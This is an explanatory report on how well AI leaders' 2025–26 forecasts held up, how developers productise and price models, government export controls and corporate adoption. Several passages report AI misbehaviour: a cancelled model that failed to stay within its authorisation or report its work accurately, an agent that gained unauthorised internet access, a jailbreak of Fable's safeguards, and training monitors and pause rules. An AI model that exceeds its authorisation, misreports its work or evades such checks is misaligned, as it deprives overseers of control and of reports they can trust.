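Todd explains two of his own mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the fast and slow trends. The fast one continued. He also misread low benchmark scores. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in a few months, a steady trend would take it from 10% to 20% in about the same time, but it is tempting to add another two points and predict 12%. (The doubling has to stop as the score approaches 100%.)

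He may have been too optimistic about revenue. His median forecast was that the leading developers' combined annualised revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached roughly $130 billion by the autumn, so his forecast will probably prove too high unless it includes a lot of revenue from other companies.

Very few people expected the progress in mathematics. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of that importance by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, did predict the progress in July 2025, but Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

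Todd draws a rule of thumb from the leaders' record that something they predict will happen in six months will take six to 18. He derived the rule after seeing the results, so it still needs testing on new forecasts. It also describes leaders as a group, and their predicted dates are not always too early. Taylor's collection includes OpenAI's forecast that AI would make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. The Navier–Stokes solution came more than a year ahead of that schedule.

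### Epoch AI's check of forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress up to the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, making them much more optimistic about AI than most of Todd's groups.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
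|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-Bench Verified and too low on the other two. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but that was when the reported result was 66.3%. The forecast differs from the corrected result by more than 12 points.

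The median FrontierMath forecast shifted while the survey was open, after OpenAI announced its o3 model and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median was around 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and around 10% above it afterwards. A single impressive release can move forecasts too far, so people may also overreact when they revise their AGI dates after a launch like Astra's.

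Revenue was the big surprise. The forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion of combined annualised revenue, but they reached $30.4 billion. The survey gave an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents used growth rates of up to threefold a year, but even tripling the correct figure would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

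Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. If they had judged their uncertainty well, about 80% of the ranges would have contained it. The share was 87% for RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. Respondents judged their uncertainty fairly well on most benchmarks but were overconfident about revenue.

### Amodei on code

In March 2025 Amodei said of AI writing 90% of code, "I think we’ll be there in three to six months", which put the deadline at September 2025. He added that AI might be writing almost all code by March 2026. He did not say whose code he meant, and whether he was right depends on that.

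| Whose code | Evidence closest to the deadline | Verdict | Later figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some teams at Anthropic | About 90% | Met | |
| All of Anthropic | About 50% in October 2025 | Missed | 70–90% in January 2026, over 90% in September 2026 |
| Google | 50% of new code in autumn 2025 | Missed | 75% in April 2026 |
| The whole industry | 42% in a survey covering 2025 | Missed | No measurement |

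The first two rows rely on Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which counts code that staff merged into shared projects. If we also count scripts that somebody ran once and threw away, Anthropic's share was probably closer to 90% than 50%. The January range comes from an Anthropic spokesperson quoted by Fortune (2026), and the Google and industry figures come from EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The industry survey includes code that AI "significantly assisted", so it probably overstates how much AI wrote.

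The forecast is most naturally read as covering the whole industry, in which case he was clearly wrong. Read charitably, as covering only Anthropic, it came true but up to a year late. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to its code in September 2026. That was 18 months after the forecast, the latest Todd's rule allows for a six-month promise. This evidence is imperfect because, as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out, the prospectus doesn't define a "contribution" or show how much of the code people had to correct.

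In October 2025, after his forecast had missed, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then said this applied to "many teams" but not uniformly. Redwood Research considers this response more worrying than the original optimism, and advises against trusting Amodei's offhand statements unless Anthropic backs them up with something precise.

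We can also score a forecast by how much probability it gave to what happened. Redwood Research reads "three to six months" as a 65% chance by the sixth month, which leaves 35% for a miss. A doubter who gave the forecast only a 20% chance put 80% on a miss, or 2.3 times as much. Statisticians measure the doubter's advantage as the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, which is about 1.2 bits. This advantage is real but small, and we would need several such results to be confident that the doubter was the better forecaster.

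Even if AI had written as much code as forecast, it would have contributed less than that share suggests. Redwood Research guessed that engineers who had AI write 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to produce low-value code. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that in September 2026 Claude "led" only 26% of Anthropic's research and development, although it collaborated on about 90%.

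### Altman on agents and Musk on superhuman AI

AI Forecast Ledger also counts Altman's claim that agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss. This verdict depends heavily on what "join" means. The claim came true if it only required the first agents to do useful work in a few companies, since programmers were already using agents that year, but it failed badly if agents had to become commonplace in most offices.

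One demanding, measurable test is whether agents worked more hours than people did. Even at the companies that build them, that happened only in 2026. Anthropic passed that point in March, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, and OpenAI passed it around June. Counting hours overstates how much agents work, because Anthropic's agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. A fair grade would be partial credit, since the forecast was right about the direction but too early about the scale.

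Musk said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". Taylor grades this mostly false, but notes that it is hard to judge because AI is much better at some things than others. By the end of 2025, AI was better than nearly everyone at some mathematics but still failed at many simple computer tasks, so Musk was wrong if "smarter" means better at everything.

In 2025 Musk repeated the forecast with more confidence and a stricter definition. He said that digital superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything", might come that year, and "If it doesn't happen this year, next year for sure." In October OpenAI's agents succeeded only a quarter of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models, so he is almost certain to miss his deadline of the end of 2026. Taken literally, "for sure" gives a miss zero probability, unlike the "probably" in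 his 2024 forecast, so the logarithmic score would give a miss an infinite penalty.

### Why Todd and the public ledger disagree

As of its September 2026 edition, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts and found that only one had come true, the forecast that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Todd found that company leaders were nearly right, and both findings can be correct.

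The ledger's editors say they log "the loudest public predictions about AI". A prediction usually gets attention because it is extreme, and extreme predictions with short deadlines usually fail. Taylor acknowledges that her list has the same bias, since people who make notable near-term predictions tend to expect the most from AI. Todd mostly compares numerical forecasts of benchmarks and revenue. The superforecasters and experts on the panel had to answer even if their forecasts were unremarkable.

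The ledger and Todd's rule also count errors differently. Amodei's code forecast is a plain miss in the ledger but within the normal delay under Todd's rule. Five settled forecasts are too few to support a percentage anyway. The ledger is a useful warning against planning around the most quotable sentence in an interview, but it doesn't show how accurate company forecasts are in general.

### How far the record carries over to AGI

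Todd's rule comes from promises of about six months, and we can extend it to longer ones in two ways. Either the total wait is up to three times the promised one, or the delay is at most a year, however long the promise. In October 2026, Hassabis said AGI was two to three years away. The end of that range would move from 2029 to as late as 2035 under the first version, and to 2030 at the latest under the second. The record of six-month promises doesn't show which version is right.

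There are few long-range forecasts to check. Gary Marcus argues in *There are no heroes in commercial AI* that Amodei keeps moving his deadline, and cites an August 2023 podcast in which Amodei reportedly expected AGI in two to three years. That period ended in August 2026, when Amodei still described powerful AI as yet to come. Marcus paraphrases the forecast, so scoring it requires checking what Amodei said and how he defined AGI.

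Accuracy in forecasting benchmark scores is also a poor guide to whose AGI date to believe. In the survey Epoch AI analysed, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmarks slightly less accurately than people who expected them later, though the difference could easily be chance. Two people can expect the same scores next year and still disagree by decades about AGI, because they disagree about what the scores mean.

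Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model forecast AGI in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says the model correctly predicted that computing power would drive the AI boom, but that its date for AGI is about twenty years too late.

Assessments of *AI 2027* differ widely. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as the scenario described, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he reviewed. Naam finds that it overestimated the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. A hundredfold gap is about seven doublings, so if task lengths double every four months, the scenario is only a little over two years ahead of reality. But Naam also finds that real task lengths are growing more slowly than that, in which case the gap will keep widening.

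Redwood Research has asked Anthropic for intermediate predictions and offered two of its own for early 2027. It suggested that AI might by then roughly double the speed of research engineering at the leading developers, and might succeed more often than not at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full working day. OpenAI's agents scored 35% on tasks of four to eight hours in October, so OpenAI still seemed some way from the second milestone. Missing both milestones would be good evidence against Anthropic's schedule, though AI that reached both would still fall short of powerful AI.

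### Whether ability has outrun economic effect

Altman said in 2026 that OpenAI had been "roughly right on technological predictions and pretty wrong on the social and economic implications" (quoted in Wolfe, 2026, *A.I. Predictions Failing To Come True*). In May he said he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then, and was "delighted to be wrong", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions*. The Yale Budget Lab had found no major shift in the jobs most exposed to AI.

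Amodei changed his emphasis too. He had warned that half of entry-level white-collar jobs were at risk, but now argues that if AI does 90% of a job, people will do the other 10% and get far more done. His warning has not yet been proved wrong, since the five years he gave in January 2026 run until 2031. The economist David Autor suggests that AI executives may have noticed that the labour market was changing more slowly than they expected, or realised that it was bad business to say their product would destroy the economy. The second explanation is plausible because both companies are preparing to sell shares, but the employment data support the first.

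In November 2026 the commentator Hanania turned this into a general objection. He wrote that people in the industry ask us to trust their predictions because they have been right so often, but that they have been right about AI improving very quickly, which is a different claim from AI transforming the world. He asked "Where is the growth? The job loss?" and argued that their success on the first claim makes the lack of disruption more puzzling.

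One possible reply is the "diffusion gap" described in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, which is the time between when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it actually does half of them. The gap exists because companies have to buy the systems, train them for particular uses and satisfy regulators. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. AI has spread faster so far, and the essay gives a 25% chance that the gap will be under three years and a 50% chance that it will be under ten. On this view, the gap has not begun, because today's AI can't yet do 90% of those jobs, so the lack of mass unemployment in 2026 is no evidence that it won't come later.

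Slow diffusion could mean that large effects are still to come, but supporters of this argument could use it to excuse almost any delay unless they also say when they would give it up. It also doesn't make the leaders' past forecasts more accurate. Altman expected visible job losses by 2026, and slow diffusion is a reason he should have expected fewer. Revenue is the best evidence in the leaders' favour, since even optimists underestimated it. But customers may be paying for trials that never change how they work.

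Even widespread use of AI may not reduce employment. In an interview quoted by Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), Hinton gives two reasons why his radiology forecast failed. Cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, which kept radiologists busy. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who "didn't particularly like people" and only interpreted scans, while most radiologists do much more. Both reasons could hold even if AI read scans well, so predicting the technology's arrival more accurately would not have corrected his forecast for the profession.

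## How developers turn general AI into products

Part of the gap between what AI models can do and their economic effect arises within the companies that develop them, because a model can't change anyone's job until somebody can buy it. Developers have to turn a model's abilities into a product with a price, support and limits on use, a process known as productisation. In 2026 this took weeks for some models and months for others, and OpenAI abandoned one model shortly before its planned launch.

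### From internal use to a cheaper version

Developers usually try a new model on their own work first. OpenAI reports that its engineers used GPT-6 Astra to find out why its coding agent, Codex, was responding slowly in a test environment. The problem was how the software allocated memory. Fixing it cut the delay at each turn by a factor of 25, though peak memory use rose by about 30%.

Internal use saves staff time, and the developer hears about failures from people who can describe them precisely. But it can make a product look better than it would to customers, because engineers at an AI company know how to word a request and don't pay for the answer. Security concerns can restrict even this stage. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might have critical hacking ability, and it then required monitoring of all Astra's work with software tools (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical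 capabilities*, 2026).

Formal testing comes next. Testers try to get harmful help out of the model, which is known as red-teaming, and check whether it stays within its instructions. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company used more than 700,000 processor-hours (about 80 years on one processor) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that defeat a model's safeguards in many situations.

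Testing brings in no revenue and can lead a developer to cancel a product. In late September OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but didn't quite meet the bar for staying within its authorisation or telling users what work it had done (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). These are commercial as well as safety faults, since a buyer would have to check everything such an agent reported. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the failed test probably delayed its flagship by weeks rather than months.

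A model that passes often goes to selected customers first. During the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI wanted to learn whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether honest users could still finish their work. The second question is hard to answer in a laboratory. People send much the same requests whether they want to fix a flaw or exploit it, so a strict filter blocks both groups.

Some models never leave this stage. When Anthropic put Claude Fable 5.1 on general sale in September, it limited Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The previous versions of Fable and Mythos were the same underlying model, with extra safeguards on Fable for public use. Ordinary customers may therefore never get the unrestricted version.

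General release brings in most of the money and exposes the model to far more users than any preview. Anthropic requires that Fable customers' data be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and concedes that this does real harm to its business with customers. Local law can restrict a general release. OpenAI launched "dots", agents that run continuously and ask before taking sensitive actions, for paying subscribers in September. Individual users in the European Union, Switzerland and Britain could not get them because of regulations, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT maker wants to be the app store for AI*.

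Cheaper versions of a model follow quickly. OpenAI charged $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol in June and later cut the price to $20. On 22 September it released GPT-6 Sol at $10, according to Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026). A week later, 26 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which it described as almost as powerful as Astra at a fifth of the price.

Anthropic did something similar with Claude Opus 5, which was cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. A cheaper model reaches customers who would never pay the top price, but it also takes sales from the flagship. The developer accepts that loss partly because a competitor would otherwise make those sales. Waiting a month or two can save a buyer more than any discount it could negotiate, provided the cheaper model is nearly as good at the buyer's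 work.

### OpenAI's two priorities

OpenAI stopped offering video generation in 2026 and prioritized two products, a personal assistant and an AI that can do hard tasks at work. Its president, Greg Brockman, attributed the decision to a shortage of computing power. He told Kantrowitz in the interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that "we are not even going to have enough compute to fund those two things", so a third product would have taken capacity from both.

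Brockman also had a technical reason. OpenAI built its Sora video models very differently from its GPT models, and improving both kinds meant running two research programmes. OpenAI kept image generation because it runs on the GPT architecture. It also continued Sora research for robotics, which Brockman expects to become important later.

The choice depends partly on a disputed view of how to reach AGI. Brockman thinks it is settled that text models will lead to AGI. Yann LeCun thinks they lack a world model, which video models are one attempt to supply. When asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on GPT, Brockman answered "absolutely, yes". If LeCun is right, OpenAI has cut back the wrong line of work, though its robotics research gives it some protection.

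In July OpenAI released the first version of a "superapp" that combines chat, coding and web browsing. Users choose between a mode for programmers and one for other office work. Andrew Ambrosino, who leads the app, told Big Technology that the company left the choice to users because it often can't tell what they want (*OpenAI's Plans For Its New ChatGPT Superapp*).

OpenAI plans to give subscribers one assistant, at a desk, on a phone or in a car, that picks the models, tools and agents for each request. Alexander Embiricos, who runs OpenAI's business products, doubts that many separate brands will survive the arrival of AGI and expects a single system that can do whatever he needs, according to Finance.ua's *OpenAI готовит масштабное обновление ChatGPT*. In September OpenAI also opened ChatGPT to outside software companies, including Adobe, giving them access to 1.2 billion weekly users.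 This gives OpenAI something like an app store, so it can offer video editing or hotel booking without assigning its own researchers to them.

### The other developers and the resellers

Anthropic, which calls its business model "pay-for-intelligence", sells mainly to businesses and programmers. In 2025, usage-based payments brought in about $3.8 billion of its $4.6 billion revenue and subscriptions brought in $789 million, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier.

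The approach suits a company short of computing power because every request brings in money, whereas answering free chatbot users costs money. But it can leave the company dependent on a few large customers. Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and some of its largest customers could cut their spending or leave. Anthropic also gives up some revenue to the cloud companies that sell Claude. Reuters calculated that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar from these sales in 2025.

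Google often releases new versions of its Gemini models and puts them into products people already use, including its search engine, email and phones, so it doesn't have to persuade those users to install anything. It can also improve search results without charging for a model, which makes its progress harder to judge from its prices. Its agent, Spark, competes with OpenAI's dots.

Meta offers consumers an agent called Muse. In September it showed a small device that runs Muse and resembles the Tamagotchi toy of the 1990s. The device could ship by December. Meta has little business software to sell alongside an agent, so it depends more than its competitors on people wanting one for personal use.

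Microsoft and Amazon resell other developers' models as well as building their own. Microsoft's cloud offers both GPT and Claude. Amazon began previewing OpenAI's models on 28 April 2026, the day after OpenAI and Microsoft published the terms that ended Microsoft's exclusive rights. When Amazon put GPT-5.6 on sale in July, it matched OpenAI's own prices and let customers count purchases towards what they had already committed to spend on Amazon Web Services, according to Amazon (2026). A company that had overestimated its need for servers could therefore spend the remainder on GPT-5.6 without asking for a new budget.

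Resellers can earn a fee whichever developer customers prefer, so they don't have to guess which one will reach AGI first. They also have less reason to push the most expensive model. At an event in December, AWS introduced software that sends easy questions to cheaper models, along with spending limits for each user or team. It also launched its own low-cost coding model, Ergo, according to ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026). If customers adopt Ergo and the software that redirects easy questions, OpenAI and Anthropic may lose much of their routine work while keeping the hard questions.

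### The AWS and OpenAI engineering service

On 1 December AWS and OpenAI announced that their engineers would work together inside customers' companies. Forward-deployed engineers, as the industry calls them, work with the customer's staff to build a system around the customer's data and software, instead of handing over a finished product. The two companies describe the service as the first that a cloud provider and an AI laboratory have staffed jointly, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIとAWSが協業拡大、サイバーセキュリティ向けAIモデル「GPT-6 Cyber」をBedrockで提供* (2026).

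The teams come from AWS, OpenAI and a separate OpenAI deployment company. According to unwire.hk's *AWS re:Invent 2026 Sam Altman 現身 AWS 與 OpenAI 擴大 AI 合作* (2026), AWS engineers look after the cloud infrastructure and keep the system running, while OpenAI engineers choose the models and work out how to apply them. They connect the models to existing software, help the customer meet its security and legal requirements, and move the system from trial to daily use. The finished system stays in the customer's AWS account.

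The customer has some control because it keeps the data and the surrounding software when the engineers leave. Switching to another model may still be hard, because OpenAI's staff will have chosen the original one and designed the work around it. The reports of the announcement don't include a price.

The service is also evidence about timing, because it shows that the two companies think customers still need teams of human engineers to put today's models to work, whatever Altman expects of OpenAI's next models. This suggests the models' ability is no longer the only obstacle in many offices, and perhaps not the main one. A much better model might do some of the engineers' work, but it would still need permission to read a bank's records.

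### Paying by token, by seat or by result

| Price | Buyer's main risk | Seller's main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Per token | Long or failed attempts run up the bill | Customers cut back or switch to a cheaper model |
| Per seat (a flat fee for each user) | Staff don't use what the company has paid for | Heavy users cost more than they pay |
| Per result | The agreed measure counts poor work as success | Failed attempts earn nothing |

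Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists current prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Rereading text stored from an earlier request costs only $0.20 per million tokens. Suppose an agent has to compare contracts totaling 200,000 tokens, or roughly 150,000 words. It takes 50 steps, needs the contracts at every step, and writes 20,000 tokens in all.

| Item | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
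|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | 200,000 | $8.00 | $1.60 |
| 49 readings of the stored text | 9,800,000 | $0.20 | $1.96 |
| Writing | 20,000 | $40.00 | $0.80 |
| Total | | | $4.36 |

The example leaves out any charge for storing the text. If the text were not stored, the 49 later readings would cost $78.40, so a badly designed agent can cost nearly 20 times as much as a well-designed one doing the same job.

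If the agent gets the comparison right half the time, the buyer pays for two attempts per success, or $8.72. If an employee who costs $60 an hour also spends ten minutes checking whether each attempt failed, that adds $20 per success, more than twice the cost of the tokens. A cut in token prices therefore helps this buyer much less than a more reliable model would.

When developers charge by the token, the buyer bears most of this uncertainty, and some organisations have already pulled back because of the cost, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*. Developers have begun to advertise the cost of a finished task instead of the token price. OpenAI says Astra needs fewer tokens and retries than earlier models. Buyers can check that only by running their own work through Astra and an earlier model.

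A fixed price per seat makes the customer's bill predictable and moves the risk of heavy use to the seller. OpenAI includes GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT plans at $100 and $200 a month. For customers who pay by the token, it lists rates of $10 for input, $1 for stored input and $50 for output. At those rates, the contract job would cost $12.80 on Astra, so sixteen such jobs would cost more than the $200 monthly fee.

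A flat subscription fee often doesn't buy unlimited access to the newest model. OpenAI caps the number of messages to limit its costs. Anthropic used a deadline for the same purpose. *Claude Fable 5 Costs Double Opus But Stays Free Until June 22* reports that the company included Fable 5 in its subscriptions only until 22 June, after which users had to buy credits.

A seller that charges by result bears the cost of failure. In the contract example, it would need to charge more than $8.72 per correct comparison to cover tokens at list price. If a new model raised the success rate from 50% to 80%, the token cost per correct comparison would fall to $5.45, and the seller would keep the difference until competitors forced the price down. Under token pricing, the buyer would get that saving at once. A buyer who expects fast progress should therefore be wary of fixing a price per result for several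 years.

The harder problem is agreeing on what counts as a result. Buyers and sellers can do this fairly easily for a customer-service query, which the AI either settles or passes to a person, but an error in a legal opinion may not appear for years. OpenAI and Microsoft had the same trouble agreeing on what counts as AGI, and a seller paid by result has a similar reason to interpret success generously.

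### Research slowed for safety

Safety problems can delay a product before there is anything to test. As part of a wider slowdown, OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the July attack on outside systems, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. Work on customer-facing products continued, according to Fortune (2026), and GPT-6 Astra went on sale 16 days later. The slowdown mostly threatened products for 2027 and later, which depend on training runs that OpenAI had not yet started.

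OpenAI has permanently added automated monitors that watch its more capable models during training that involves tools. It estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used for that training. If the monitors flag a probable breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI acknowledges "great cost and delays" to its most advanced research but has not said how many weeks it lost.

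Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* called the slowdown unusual for OpenAI, which had greatly sped up its vetting of new models as competition grew. Soon afterwards, on 25 September, OpenAI slowed down again, suspending development of some models after an agent gained unauthorised access to the internet.

Anthropic also delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). Since two leading developers have made the same decision, such delays are probably not specific to one company. A two-week pause barely affects a forecast for 2028, but if every large jump in ability requires more security work, the pauses will add up, and few published timelines allow for them.

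In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman said OpenAI should not train or release a model unless it can make a credible case that people can control the model. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra two weeks later, which is some evidence that he meant it, at least when a replacement was coming soon.

### The US government's role in June 2026

In early June, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government powerful new models up to 30 days before release. The order rejected any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026). Within weeks, the government removed one developer's newest models from sale and limited another's.

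On 12 June, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government used export-control powers to order the company to cut off access to the models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

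The government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), CNN identified Amazon, which resells Claude and has invested in Anthropic, as the company that found it. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

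Anthropic's strongest point was about procedure, because the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch and this early cooperation had not protected the company. But Anthropic also expected somebody to eventually find a universal jailbreak. A government that believes a model could help attackers on a large scale has some reason to act before that happens.

OpenAI's case was milder. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for a month and expected to release it in stages, but it did not expect officials to approve each customer or limit the launch to about 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI called its compliance voluntary but said such a process should not become the long-term default. Altman accepted the case for extensive safety tests but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government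 picking the customers", as quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | The government allows Mythos 5 for some trusted US organisations; OpenAI starts its limited GPT-5.6 preview |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both Anthropic models |
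| 1 July | Anthropic begins restoring access |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 goes on general sale through Amazon |

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards for these and later models. Frenkel and Swanson report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models* that the Commerce Department kept the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke those commitments or circumstances changed.

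Critics of different political leanings said the result was effectively licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described it as involuntary preapproval, and the Center for American Progress wrote that the system was "voluntary" in name only. They are largely right about June. A developer may decline to show its model to the government, but it now knows that officials can take the model off the market a few days after launch, so the order's rejection of licensing offers little reassurance.

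The delays were short, about 19 days for Anthropic and 13 for OpenAI, and they hardly matter to a forecast of AGI. But a customer that had moved its work to Fable 5 that week would have lost access to the model on a Friday evening with no warning. The delays also add a step between laboratory and product that no developer controls. Officials would presumably examine a system much more closely if its developer called it AGI.

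### One launch or a series of releases

The developers are planning a series of releases. In under five months OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 and cancelled a model in between. Brockman made his "AGI era" statement alongside one of those releases, which was priced per million tokens like any other. Altman accepts the charter's definition of AGI but told Fortune that arguing over whether a system is "exactly this or exactly that" can hide how much is changing. Embiricos's single system would merge existing products, which OpenAI has already started to do.

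Developers also have economic reasons to release AI in small steps. Each release brings in money for the next round of computing and shows the developer how people use and misuse the model. A company that waited until it had finished AGI would have to pay for years of computing without that income, while its competitors sold something nearly as good.

But steady releases don't prove that ability grows steadily inside the laboratory. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem using a system OpenAI had not released. The public gets a version of Mythos with more safeguards, and the scrapped Astra never reached customers. A developer could build a system far more capable than its current products and use it for its own research for months, because it was not safe enough to sell or was worth more in-house. Customers would then see a series of modest upgrades, even if the laboratory had made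 one large jump.

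## How large companies are adopting general AI

Large companies buy these upgrades and plan for agents and automation, but hardly any plan for AGI by name. Most are still far from making full use of the AI already available.

### What companies plan for

Annual reports are a good place to look for companies' plans because companies face legal risk for what they say in them. WSB-TV's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (2026) reports the results of a search of SEC filings by The Motley Fool, an investment publisher, for "AGI", "superintelligence" and three similar terms. The Motley Fool counted only passages about a company's own business, such as its risks, products or spending. Of the 515 companies in the S&P 500 and Nasdaq-100 share indexes, 437 mentioned AI in annual reports filed in 2026, but only Meta used any of the AGI terms. Meta develops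 AI, so none of the companies that only buy it used those terms.

The terms are a little more common in other filings, such as quarterly reports and press releases. Caporal, who wrote up the results, counts 29 companies of all sizes that used one of the terms between January 2023 and mid-October 2026, including seven from the two indexes. Fourteen companies described AGI as an opportunity and six as a risk. The search would have missed a company that expected AI to do most of its office work but didn't use these terms.

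*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2025) examined the annual reports of more than 7,000 US companies. For the 2024 reporting year, 51% mentioned AI and 43% listed it as a risk. About a quarter listed it as a risk but didn't mention it in the description of their business, which suggests that many companies see AI mainly as an external risk. The researchers then closely read the AI risk statements of 50 companies. Most were about the law or competition, including the danger of adopting AI too slowly. None were about dangerous AI capabilities or AI displacing workers.

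Surveys of executives show much the same thing. *Rewiring the C-suite* (IBM Institute for Business Value, 2026) surveyed 2,000 chief executives between February and April 2026, at organisations with median revenue of $5.8 billion. The study doesn't mention AGI, and its chapter on unpredictable futures is about quantum computing. IBM's choice of topics isn't neutral, because it sells quantum computers and its own chief executive gives today's methods almost no chance of reaching AGI. The executives surveyed said AI already made 25% of their operational decisions, such as price updates and stock allocation, without human intervention, and they expected 48% by 2030.

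Gartner surveyed 469 senior executives and found that 80% of chief executives expected AI to force a medium or high degree of change in how their companies operate, according to IT-Online. Gartner calls the goal "autonomous business", in which software agents make decisions and act on them. This overlaps with what developers say AGI would do, but it is a general direction with no date for AGI.

Boards of directors appear more impatient to adopt AI than the executives they oversee. In BCG's *Split Decisions* (2026), a survey of 625 chief executives and directors, 61% of the chief executives said their boards were pushing AI too fast. More than half said hype was distorting the board's judgement, according to The Next Web's *Most CEOs think their boards are rushing AI*. Chief executives may have an interest in saying this, since the board judges them on the results.

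Companies can prepare for very capable AI without using the term AGI. A forecast that AI will make nearly half of operational decisions by 2030 is bold, but it is more consistent with steadily improving agents than with AGI going on sale in 2027. If executives expected software to outperform people at most paid work within a year or so, at least a few would probably tell their shareholders.

### How many companies use AI

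Estimates of AI adoption run from 18% to 88%, mostly because surveys ask different people different questions.

The best official source on AI use by U.S. firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which questions a representative sample of firms every two weeks. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. Most American firms are tiny, so this average is a poor guide to large companies. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the rate was 37%, according to Your AI Reference (2026).

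Individual workers report more use than firms do. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figure with a survey in which about 41% of individuals said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. Some of them work for large firms that have adopted it, and others use it even though their firms haven't made any decision about it.

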